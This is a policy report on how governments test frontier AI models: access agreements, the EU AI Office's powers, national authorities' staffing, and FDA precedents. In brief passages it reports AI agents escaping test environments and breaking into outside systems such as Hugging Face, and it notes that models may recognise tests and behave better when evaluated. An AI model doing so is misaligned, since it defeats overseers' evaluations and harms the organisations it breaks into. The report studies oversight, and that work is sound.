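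General tests of ability are a poor use of scarce public staff. The Institute for Progress thinks industry already runs these tests well, so its estimate assigns few people to them. Governments can add more by testing in areas where they know things that companies don't.

The clearest advantage of state-backed evaluators is secret information about threats. In October 2024 AISI argued that they are uniquely able to bring such knowledge into tests of national security risks. An intelligence agency may know which technical obstacle stopped a group from building a weapon, so a test could focus on whether a model removes that obstacle. A company without this knowledge might write hundreds of questions about steps that were never difficult. The NCSC reviewed the security design of Zero Energy, and American work on chemical and nuclear risks would probably involve the departments of energy and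 homeland security.

This advantage makes results harder to check. Outsiders cannot examine a test based on secret intelligence, so they have to trust the government's account of it. AISI already withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

Governments can also compare developers on equal terms. For the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with their safeguards disabled, so refusals did not hide what the models could do. A company can run the public version of a competitor's model, but it has no reason to expect the competitor to disable the safeguards. On ExploitBench, 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the leading models reached the most serious level of exploit on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. CAISI cautioned that it estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from this one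 benchmark, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Sharing tests and paying others to build them

ExploitBench is public and came from Carnegie Mellon University, so the two governments did not have to write it. Public bodies can also share the work in several other ways. In November 2024 AISI offered bounties for new tests and scaffolds. In July 2025 the international network of institutes published a joint exercise in testing agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber-security. The Singapore-led part covered nine languages, which few institutes could have managed alone.

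Governments can also have a company build the test, as the American centre did with Scale AI's DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale had experts prepare the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge check them. The centre and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025 and the benchmark in October 2026, according to FedScoop. That is 20 months, four times as long as Zero Energy took to build, but it includes setting up the partnership, and the work was probably not continuous. The best models still get about a third of the questions wrong, so DualChem could still be used to distinguish between models when it was released.

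Scale keeps the questions private because developers can train models to do well on tests that circulate widely. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST has taken a similar approach with a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Sharing a test with more partners increases the risk that its questions will leak. Even a test kept within government can be exposed when staff run it on a closed model, because they usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers. To keep a test private, a public body therefore needs the developer to agree not to store the questions or train on them.

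## Access to models and to what developers know

A developer that lets a public body test its model also decides which version the testers see, when they see it, and how much of what the company knows about the model to share with them. AISI cannot apply its skills to a model it cannot access. In 2026 the American government also began to influence who could get access to models.

### What each level of access shows

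Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. This shows what ordinary customers can get the model to do, but only after release, and a refusal may hide an ability. Testing a version before release gives officials time to warn hospitals or banks, although the developer may still change the model. A version without safeguards answers questions that the public version would refuse. If officials test for dangerous biology with the safeguards on, the results partly reflect how often the model refuses.

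Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working through a problem, and developers often show customers only a summary of them. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of traces to check whether a model solved a problem by trying every option or failed because the question was flawed. Traces can also include remarks that the task may be a test.

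A tester who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, so the developer never sees the questions. They can also retrain the model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Training records can show whether test questions were in the training data. Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to get access to, because outsiders may not know they exist.

| Level of access | AISI and CAISSI | AI Office |
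| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | From release | From release |
| Early version | By agreement, since 2024 | Legal reach before release disputed |
| Version without safeguards | By agreement, used by both in July 2026 | Can demand it since August 2026 |
| Reasoning traces | Open-weight models, unclear for closed ones | Can demand them since August 2026 |
| Weights | Open-weight models, no known case for closed ones | Can demand them since August 2026 |
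| Training records | Only if the developer offers them | Can demand them since August 2026 |
| Models used only inside the company | Only if the developer offers them | Legal reach disputed |

The AI Office's column mostly lists what the law allows, and there is little public evidence that the office has used the deeper levels of access. AISI and CAISI have tested more models, but they depend on agreements with developers. CAISI signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then renegotiated the first two.

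### From Mythos Preview to the withheld model

AISI had Claude Mythos Preview early enough to publish results six days after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Access within the American government was patchier. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has to defend the country's critical infrastructure, still did not have the model weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress. CISA's staff could read AISI's findings but could not use the model to look for weaknesses in the systems they protect.

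On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to give the government earlier access to models. According to Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator to two White House officials, the order requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

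According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", mainly companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is plenty for automated tests, since METR allows one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, but far too short for a laboratory trial with people. The classified benchmarks also cover only hacking, so the order does little to help test for biological risks.

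The order stated that this voluntary process would not become a licensing regime, but within weeks the government was applying much stronger pressure. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that an export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, and that the White House asked OpenAI two weeks later to stagger its next release. OpenAI's executives said at the time that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. A White House official told Quartz that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

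That is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. In early August, officials met technology leaders to finalise the review process, which would cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was not publicly known whether the White House would ever publish the details.

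A few weeks later, at the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic gave no direct reason in its announcement. It said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that reviewing frontier models would become the US government's job alone.

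A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment. Export controls had recently blocked models it developed, so the company had good reason to be cautious even without a formal order.

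The policy does not seem to have applied evenly, though. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, according to a British government statement in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The US may have finished testing Astra first, or may have worried more about Mythos 5.1.

The White House request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). All three launched on 22 September. Losing early access to models like these delays AISI's testing, but it can still test the public versions. Losing access to Mythos 5.1 was worse because Anthropic never put it on general sale.

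On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Narayan had lobbied Washington for this. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, quotes him as "very confident" of testing the latest models, but also as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has the best-funded testing body in the world, but it got its access back through diplomacy, and a larger budget for AISI would not have helped.

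### What European law allows

The European Union has written access into law, so a company that refuses the AI Office risks a fine, whereas refusing AISI breaks no rule. Three articles of the AI Act set out what the office can demand.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's published text, lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical records the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check whether the developer is following the law. This power is the most likely to shorten the knowledge lag. A request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers.

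Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member states. It can evaluate a model only if the documents were not enough to check compliance or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. Article 93 allows the Commission to request safety measures or, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding.

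Article 92 lets the Commission request access through programming interfaces or other "appropriate technical means", including source code, but does not list what else those means cover. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that the Commission can ask for source code, weights, the computers that host the model, the means to inspect and change the system while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can see.

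Two smaller provisions cover issues that AISI has to negotiate over. The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, which helps keep the questions private. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes of use, so a developer could not make a model look weak by rationing tokens. On paper, this is stronger than any access AISI or CAISI is known to have had. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

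It is less clear how far these powers reach before a model goes on sale. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts questioned whether they do after models from several companies escaped their test environments and got into real systems. The Commission can argue that they do, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The July regulation also lets it urgently stop a model from reaching the market, which would make little sense if it could act only after release. The case looks weaker for a model that a company never intends to sell.

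US export controls could also bar a company from sharing a model abroad while the EU demands access to it, which would force the company to break one side's rules. The AI Act cannot resolve that conflict, and the company would probably follow the rules of the larger market.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office began holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers in August 2025, but it had no power to compel answers until 2 August 2026. The European Commission still calls these dialogues its first choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

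The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 companies. The requests were mostly about safety and copyright, and could lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the riskiest models had to answer additional questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

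The Commission took a harder tone in September, when a spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that it could recall a model, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office sent the requests because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The original report is Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

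This is some evidence that legal power helps, since a body without it could only have accepted those documents or asked again with no way to compel an answer. But requesting documents is the easiest of the office's powers to use, and the office does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92.

The office can also learn about models without testing them or relying on the companies to cooperate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a tool through which people who work with AI developers can securely report possible violations. An employee could use it to tell the office about a dangerous internal model that the office had not asked about in any formal request. Nobody outside the office knows yet how many people have used the tool, or whether the office's staff could tell a serious report from a mistaken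 one.

### What the office cannot do without enough experts

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each company the office wrote to in August. Not all of those companies build frontier models, but checking a long set of technical answers takes more than one person.

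A decision demanding access also has to specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. Someone who has never run a frontier evaluation might forget to ask for a version without safeguards, or set the minimum speed too low for long agent runs. The office could then get a poor test even if the developer complied fully. If the office requested the model's weights, it would also need an expensive secure facility to store them.

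In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Access to a model does not reveal those choices. Lena proposes a public list of such decisions that developers would have to disclose, and mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the companies. The office would also need experts to read the documents it receives. Teams on site would learn much more than the office could from a questionnaire, but it would struggle to staff them.

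The law allows the office to bring in outside experts, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the office's own staff. When choosing an expert, the Commission must also consider any contracts the person has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It may still appoint someone who has had such contracts, but many experienced testers gained their skills through this work. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but that is a long time to wait at the current pace of model development.

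### The halt to CAISSI's publications

A regulator can also learn about a model from another government's tests, if it gets to see the results. Seeing them became harder in June 2026. Budd cites a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June on the White House reining in CAISSI, and refers to reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Publication did not stop entirely, since the centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out in July. But the White House later gained more control over the centre through an informal reporting arrangement, which ABC News described in November.

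There is a reasonable security case for keeping some results secret. Attackers can use a detailed report on what a model can hack to learn which model to use and which defences fail against it. If the government finds a problem first, it can fix important systems before anyone else knows. Secret benchmarks are also harder for developers to train on, and the NSA can use intelligence about real attacks that it could never publish. Budd, who objected to the halt, accepted much of this. In his letter, he praised the NSA's expertise and warned about foreign theft of American technology and attempts to corrupt AI systems.

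Budd objected that openness also has security benefits. When CAISI published its work on DeepSeek, it warned American businesses about weaknesses in the company's models. A secret report would have reached very few of those businesses. Public findings also help outside researchers build better tests. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and publish what they could.

The Federation of American Scientists objects more to the order's structure. The NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The extra step would take time, which matters if the government has only 30 days, but the assessors could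 check the benchmarks in advance instead of reviewing each model.

The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. A company could therefore release a model without learning about a weakness the government had found in it. The NSA would presumably tell the company about a serious weakness, but no public document requires it to.

A government can publish part of an evaluation and keep the rest secret. AISI publishes scores, token limits and a general description of the test, but withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. It could also delay a report until defenders have had time to fix their systems. Security is a strong reason to keep particular attacks secret, but a weak reason to withhold whether a model passed, particularly when the developer is about to publish its own scores in a system card.

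### How silence slows other regulators

Most governments cannot afford a body like AISI, so they depend heavily on what others publish. Suppose a smaller institute wants to build a realistic network range. AISI has published that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so the institute knows it should build something harder. If AISI had kept the result secret, the institute could have put most of a year's work into a test that was already out of date.

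Published results also let evaluators catch each other's mistakes. If two bodies test the same model and one gets a much lower score, that body may have used too few tokens or a poor scaffold. Without a second result, a low score looks reassuring even when the testing was poor. Nobody outside CAISSI can now make this comparison for work it keeps secret.

The EU's AI Office could supply some of the missing information. Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on EU findings if these are in a form they can use. But the law protects business secrets, so the office may not be able to share the most useful documents it obtains. Governments could exchange classified results privately, as allies do with other intelligence, but this would help Britain far more than Brazil or Kenya.

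### Missing access or missing skill

The knowledge lag is the time a public body waits for access or information, plus the time it then needs to turn what it gets into a finding. A few cases from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how long each part takes.

| Case | Delay | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI and DeepSeek R1 | About 8 months | Staff, priorities or both, since the weights were public |
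| AISI and Claude Mythos Preview | 6 days after announcement | Little delay, since AISI had early access |
| AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1 | At least 5 weeks | Access |
| Governments and METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 | 47 days, if they relied on the system card | Access to what Anthropic knew |

These delays are only a rough measure of the knowledge lag. The five weeks for Mythos 5.1 are the time between its release and Narayan's announcement, and AISI may have waited longer for the model itself.

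AISI's problem is mostly access to models. Once it has a model, it can produce a first cyber result in about a week or two. If it first has to wait five weeks for the model, the wait makes up roughly 70–85% of the delay, and doubling AISI's technical staff would shorten only the testing time. If a company never mentions a model, nearly all of the delay is due to missing access.

The AI Office can demand more from developers than AISI has ever been offered, but it took three weeks to send its first formal questions and has few people to judge the answers. More legal powers would help it little until it has more experts. CAISI is harder to judge, because the American government can clearly get models when it wants to. The case of DeepSeek R1 suggests that CAISI has been slow even with full access, but since June 2026 outsiders have had too few results to tell whether it has improved.

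Skill and access also affect each other. Developers have a reason to give AISI early models because its testers find weaknesses the companies want to fix, and a body that found nothing useful would have less to offer. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the most capable public testers in the world, so skill doesn't guarantee access.

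## National market surveillance authorities in the European Union

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national market surveillance authorities oversee most of the AI systems that other companies build on them. These authorities check whether products on sale comply with EU law, and they usually work on products such as toys, machines and radio equipment. The AI Act adds software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Checking this software takes different skills from frontier testing, and most countries were late even in choosing who would do it.

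### From complaint to withdrawal

Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about an AI system. For example, a rejected job applicant might suspect that a tool for ranking applicants marks down foreign names. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls such complaints essential to enforcement. An investigation can also start with a serious incident. The company that sells the tool normally has 15 days to report one, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority must act within seven days of the report. It can also choose a product to investigate on its own initiative. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, its staff may buy samples under a false identity.

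The authority then asks for documents. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of Article 74, which gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the company used to train, validate and test it. Staff can get this access remotely, for example through a programming interface. Authorities can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and have already tried tests and checks based on the company's documents and data.

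To test the ranking tool, the authority could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. A good statistician could do this in a few days with very little computing power. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers within 15 working days.

If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the tool in its own country and notify the Commission and the other governments, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities have to restrict the tool too. If one does, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. Employers in other countries could therefore still be using the tool more than half a year after the first authority found it unlawful.

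An authority can act against a high-risk system without testing it if the system has no CE mark (the label that declares a product meets EU law), no declaration of conformity or no entry in the EU database. If the company does not correct the fault, the authority can take the system off the market. An authority with few engineers will probably handle many of these cases.

Earlier EU product law also puts document checks before testing. Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to check documents, but to do physical and laboratory tests only where appropriate. An authority can therefore meet its legal duties while testing few products itself. The AI Act's conditions for source code follow the same order.

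### Products that change after sale

A laboratory that finds toxic paint on a toy has learnt something about every toy of that design, and the result will still be true next year. Market surveillance depends on this, because it lets a small authority test one sample and act against thousands of identical products.

An AI company can change a system on its own servers overnight for every customer. By the time the authority tests the ranking tool, the version that rejected the applicant may no longer exist. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the company, after a serious incident, to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The company must also collect data on how a high-risk system performs for as long as the system is in use.

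A company has to reassess its system only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Replacing the general-purpose model inside the ranking tool might qualify, but the company could argue that it had planned for such upgrades. An authority would need someone who understands both versions to decide whether the change qualifies.

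### Where this work meets frontier testing

A market surveillance authority checks whether one system does its declared job within the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the risks that the high-risk rules address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and weak protection against attacks. AISI instead tries to find the most a model can do. An authority could judge the ranking tool well without staff who can build a cyber range, and AISI's range builders might not know what employment law counts as discrimination.

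The authority's tests should also stay useful for longer, because a comparison of paired CVs does not become too easy as models improve. However, a model that detected the test might rank the paired CVs more fairly than it ranks real applicants.

The two kinds of work overlap when a high-risk system depends on another company's model. If the ranking tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model, the company selling the tool may not know why the model rates CVs with certain names higher. An authority that has tried and failed to get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. A national investigation can therefore depend on how well the AI Office understands the model, and the developer may have updated the model before the information arrives.

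The same regulation widens the overlap. Its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for attempts to get around them. Checking this properly requires trying to break the safeguards, as AISI's testers do with chatbots. Anyone doing this also needs protection under national law, because producing some of this material is a crime.

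### Who has been late

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private bodies that certify high-risk systems. By 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both, 12 that had partly done so and six that had named neither. In three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia), the laws took effect after the deadline, so at least 21 of the 27 member states missed it. Germany has since passed its law, which should bring the number of states that have named both to at least ten.

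Other counts are quite different. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, found eight national contact points on the European Commission's list in March 2026. Three of the eight still awaited final adoption in their own countries. The list was probably out of date, because it left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute counts as complete.

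*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that all member states notified their authorities. The count of 2,000 may include every existing product regulator, down to local offices, so it is poor evidence that each of these offices has someone who can test an AI system.

A country that has designated all its authorities may still have gaps in supervision. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. This may be because the 2025 law did not cover the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, which had just started to apply.

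The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that missed the deadline. Countries have also chosen very different structures, as four of them show.

| Country | Main authority | Legal position | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Law published on 28 July 2026 | One lead agency, with other federal and state bodies |
| Spain | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency | Agency founded in 2023, notifying authority still in a draft law in June 2026 | A dedicated AI agency, with sector regulators |
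| Ireland | Enterprise minister as contact point, with a National AI Office due to take over by August 2026 | Legal order of 2025 | 15 existing bodies |
| Netherlands | Data Protection Authority and State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure | Draft law published in April 2026 | Ten sector authorities |

Spain's approach gives technical staff one obvious place to work. Ireland and the Netherlands retain more sector knowledge, since a financial regulator, for example, already understands lending, but each of their authorities needs its own AI skills or has to borrow them. The Irish and Dutch coordinators could reduce this problem by keeping a shared technical team.

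### Staff and money

Article 70 of the AI Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, equipment and staff. Each country's authorities must have enough permanent staff with in-depth knowledge, between them, of AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. The article sets no minimum staffing level or budget. Each government reviews its authorities' needs every year, and every two years it sends the Commission its own assessment of whether their resources are adequate. The European AI Board, which represents all member states, can discuss these reports and make recommendations.

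Germany's Federal Network Agency needs an estimated 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts for this work, according to *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, a report by the German parliament's budget committee (Schäfer, Hoppermann et al., 2026). Of the specialist posts, 24 are in the highest civil service category, which normally requires a master's degree, though it can be in law as well as engineering.

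Staff and overheads at the agency will cost about €6.6 million a year. Another €6.5 million a year will mainly pay for IT systems, a connection to the EU database and a "sandbox" in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision. A further €7 million is a one-off cost. Direct staff costs are about €110,000 per specialist post, and the salary is presumably lower. The agency will therefore have the same difficulty as AISI and the AI Office in competing for people who could work at an AI company.

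Three other federal bodies need a total of 26 posts, half of them at the Federal Office for Information Security, which already has cybersecurity experts. This brings the German total to 71, equal to the number of people in the AI Office's two main enforcement units in August 2026. The German figure is the number of posts needed, though, and the government will settle many of the details in later budgets.

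The Network Agency has some staff to start with. According to a government answer to the Bundestag, its roughly 1,283 full-time telecoms posts at the start of 2026 included 34 for supervision under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That figure covers both laws, so the number working on AI was probably well below 34.

Schäfer and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of the German law at about €49 million across all levels of government, well over half of AISI's budget. The federal states and municipalities bear two thirds of it. Germany will probably get less testing skill for this money than Britain does, because it has to pay for many separate offices and a lot of legal and administrative work.

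The difficulty is much greater for small countries. If Malta had as many posts per inhabitant as Germany, it would have half a post, and a half-time employee cannot have all the expertise that Article 70 lists. Malta will have to hire far more people per inhabitant than Germany or depend on outside help.

### Shared laboratories and experts

The AI Act provides for two kinds of outside help. One is in Article 84, which requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", shared facilities that test systems, develop methods and give technical advice. They are meant to strengthen member states' capacities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152*. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 84* notes, but it sets no deadline for designating a facility.

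A shared laboratory makes good sense because the same ranking tool may be on sale in 27 countries, and one careful test is better than 27 superficial ones. It could also pay for equipment and specialists that a small country such as Malta would need only a few times a year. But national staff would still have to notice that a system needs testing, ask the laboratory the right question and defend the result in court.

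National authorities can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting in the summer of 2026, according to Politis. They may have to pay for this help. The panel also advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and has only about two experts per member state, so it could help an authority with a difficult case but could not do its routine testing.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the rules

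The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. For the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Bans on certain AI practices had applied since February 2025, and most transparency duties started in August 2026 as planned.

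The omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Previously, the office could supervise them, but not exclusively.

| System | Supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| Ranking tool built on another company's model | National authority |
| Ranking tool sold by the model's own developer | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
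| Credit-scoring system provided by a bank | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| AI in a medical device | National authority for medical devices |

This takes some of the most demanding products away from national authorities and lets one body examine a model together with the product built around it. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

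The AI Office was already short of experts, and Christoph warned before the omnibus passed that the extra duties would make this worse. The European Union regulation calls for enough permanent technical staff at the office but leaves funding to the normal budget process. The office can recover its full costs from companies that break the rules, but only after it has won a case. It can also borrow experts from national authorities if the authorities agree, but they need the same people.

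### Is the delay useful?

The main reasons the omnibus gives for the delay are that the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Both are good reasons, because in August 2026 a company in Austria or Belgium might have had no authority to ask about its duties, and an authority would have had no agreed standard to test against. Germany, whose law came only days before the original date, could hardly have had a trained team. Sixteen months is enough time to hire a small group and let it practise on chatbots, deepfakes and banned systems before the high-risk cases arrive.

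The delay also rewards governments for missing a deadline in 2025, because their lateness became a reason to postpone the rules they were supposed to enforce. Article 70 still applies, but a finance ministry can easily put off paying for inspectors who have no high-risk cases. The next reports on national resources are due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply. A government that discovers a shortage then won't have time to hire and train anyone.

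Companies can also use the extra time to avoid the rules. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The regulation explains the exemption in terms of "individual units" of the same type and model, which suits machines better than software. The seller of the ranking tool has a reason to launch it by November 2027 and describe every later change as minor, a claim that an authority without technical staff would find hard to disprove.

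The systems will change a lot in the meantime. If the cyber time horizon measured by AISI keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow more than tenfold in 16 months. Hiring tools will not improve as fast as AI hacking skills, but by late 2027 some may be agents that search for and interview candidates, which are harder to test than tools that rank them.

Germany already has a law and a list of posts, so the extra time will probably help it more than the loss of deadline pressure will hurt. The six states that had named no authority by June 2026 may use much of that time to name one, which they were due to do by August 2025.

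## When regulators built their own testing: medicines and computer security

Governments have tried before to build expert staff who can judge private companies' products. In the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added about a thousand people to review new medicines, and approval times roughly halved. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency (NSA) began evaluating the security of commercial computer systems. It completed only a few evaluations a year for most of a decade, and the US government later abandoned most of the approach.

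### The queue at the FDA

American law requires premarket approval for new medicines, which means a company cannot sell one until the FDA has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. The company runs the clinical trials and submits the data, and a team of FDA doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists decides whether the data are good enough. The FDA's skill is therefore mostly in judging other people's tests, which is closer to assessing an AI developer's safety case than to building a cyber range.

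Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took an average of about two and a half years to review and approve a new drug (Olson 2002). AIDS activists and drug companies both complained about the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* reports that the FDA blamed limits on its ability to hire and support reviewers. In 1992 the agency had 1,277 full-time posts for this work, according to *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Charging the companies was an old idea, but Woodcock and Junod write that the FDA had raised concerns for at least three decades about whether fees were wise or workable.

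### How the fees and deadlines worked

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, companies supported the act on the condition that the fees were reasonable, all of the money went towards improving reviews, and the FDA committed to specific targets.

*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) lists the first fee for an application with clinical data as $100,000. By 2004 it was $573,500. Companies also paid yearly fees for their factories and for products already on sale.

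In return, the FDA promised to answer 90% of "priority" applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve. Priority applications were for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it cut the standard deadline to ten months.

The fees funded the reviewers needed to meet the deadlines, and the faster answers gave companies a reason to keep paying. The law also lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its targets.

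Congress did not want the fees to replace public money, so it required the FDA to keep spending at least as much from its ordinary budget on reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. If spending fell below that level, the FDA could not collect or spend any fees and would have had to dismiss reviewers.

### Faster approvals

The number of review posts rose 84% to 2,346 by 2000. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, an FDA white paper, gives 2,503 for 2004. So the FDA took about 12 years to nearly double its review staff, with guaranteed funding and strong support from Congress. AISI's technical team doubled about every nine months early on, though from a much smaller base.

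| Year | Median approval time, standard drugs | Median approval time, priority drugs | Fees as a share of review spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 27 months | 21 months | 7% |
| 1995 | 18 months | 5 months | 35% |
| 1997 | 15 months | 6 months | 36% |
| 1999 | 14 months | 6 months | 43% |
| 2001 | 14 months | 6 months | 50% |

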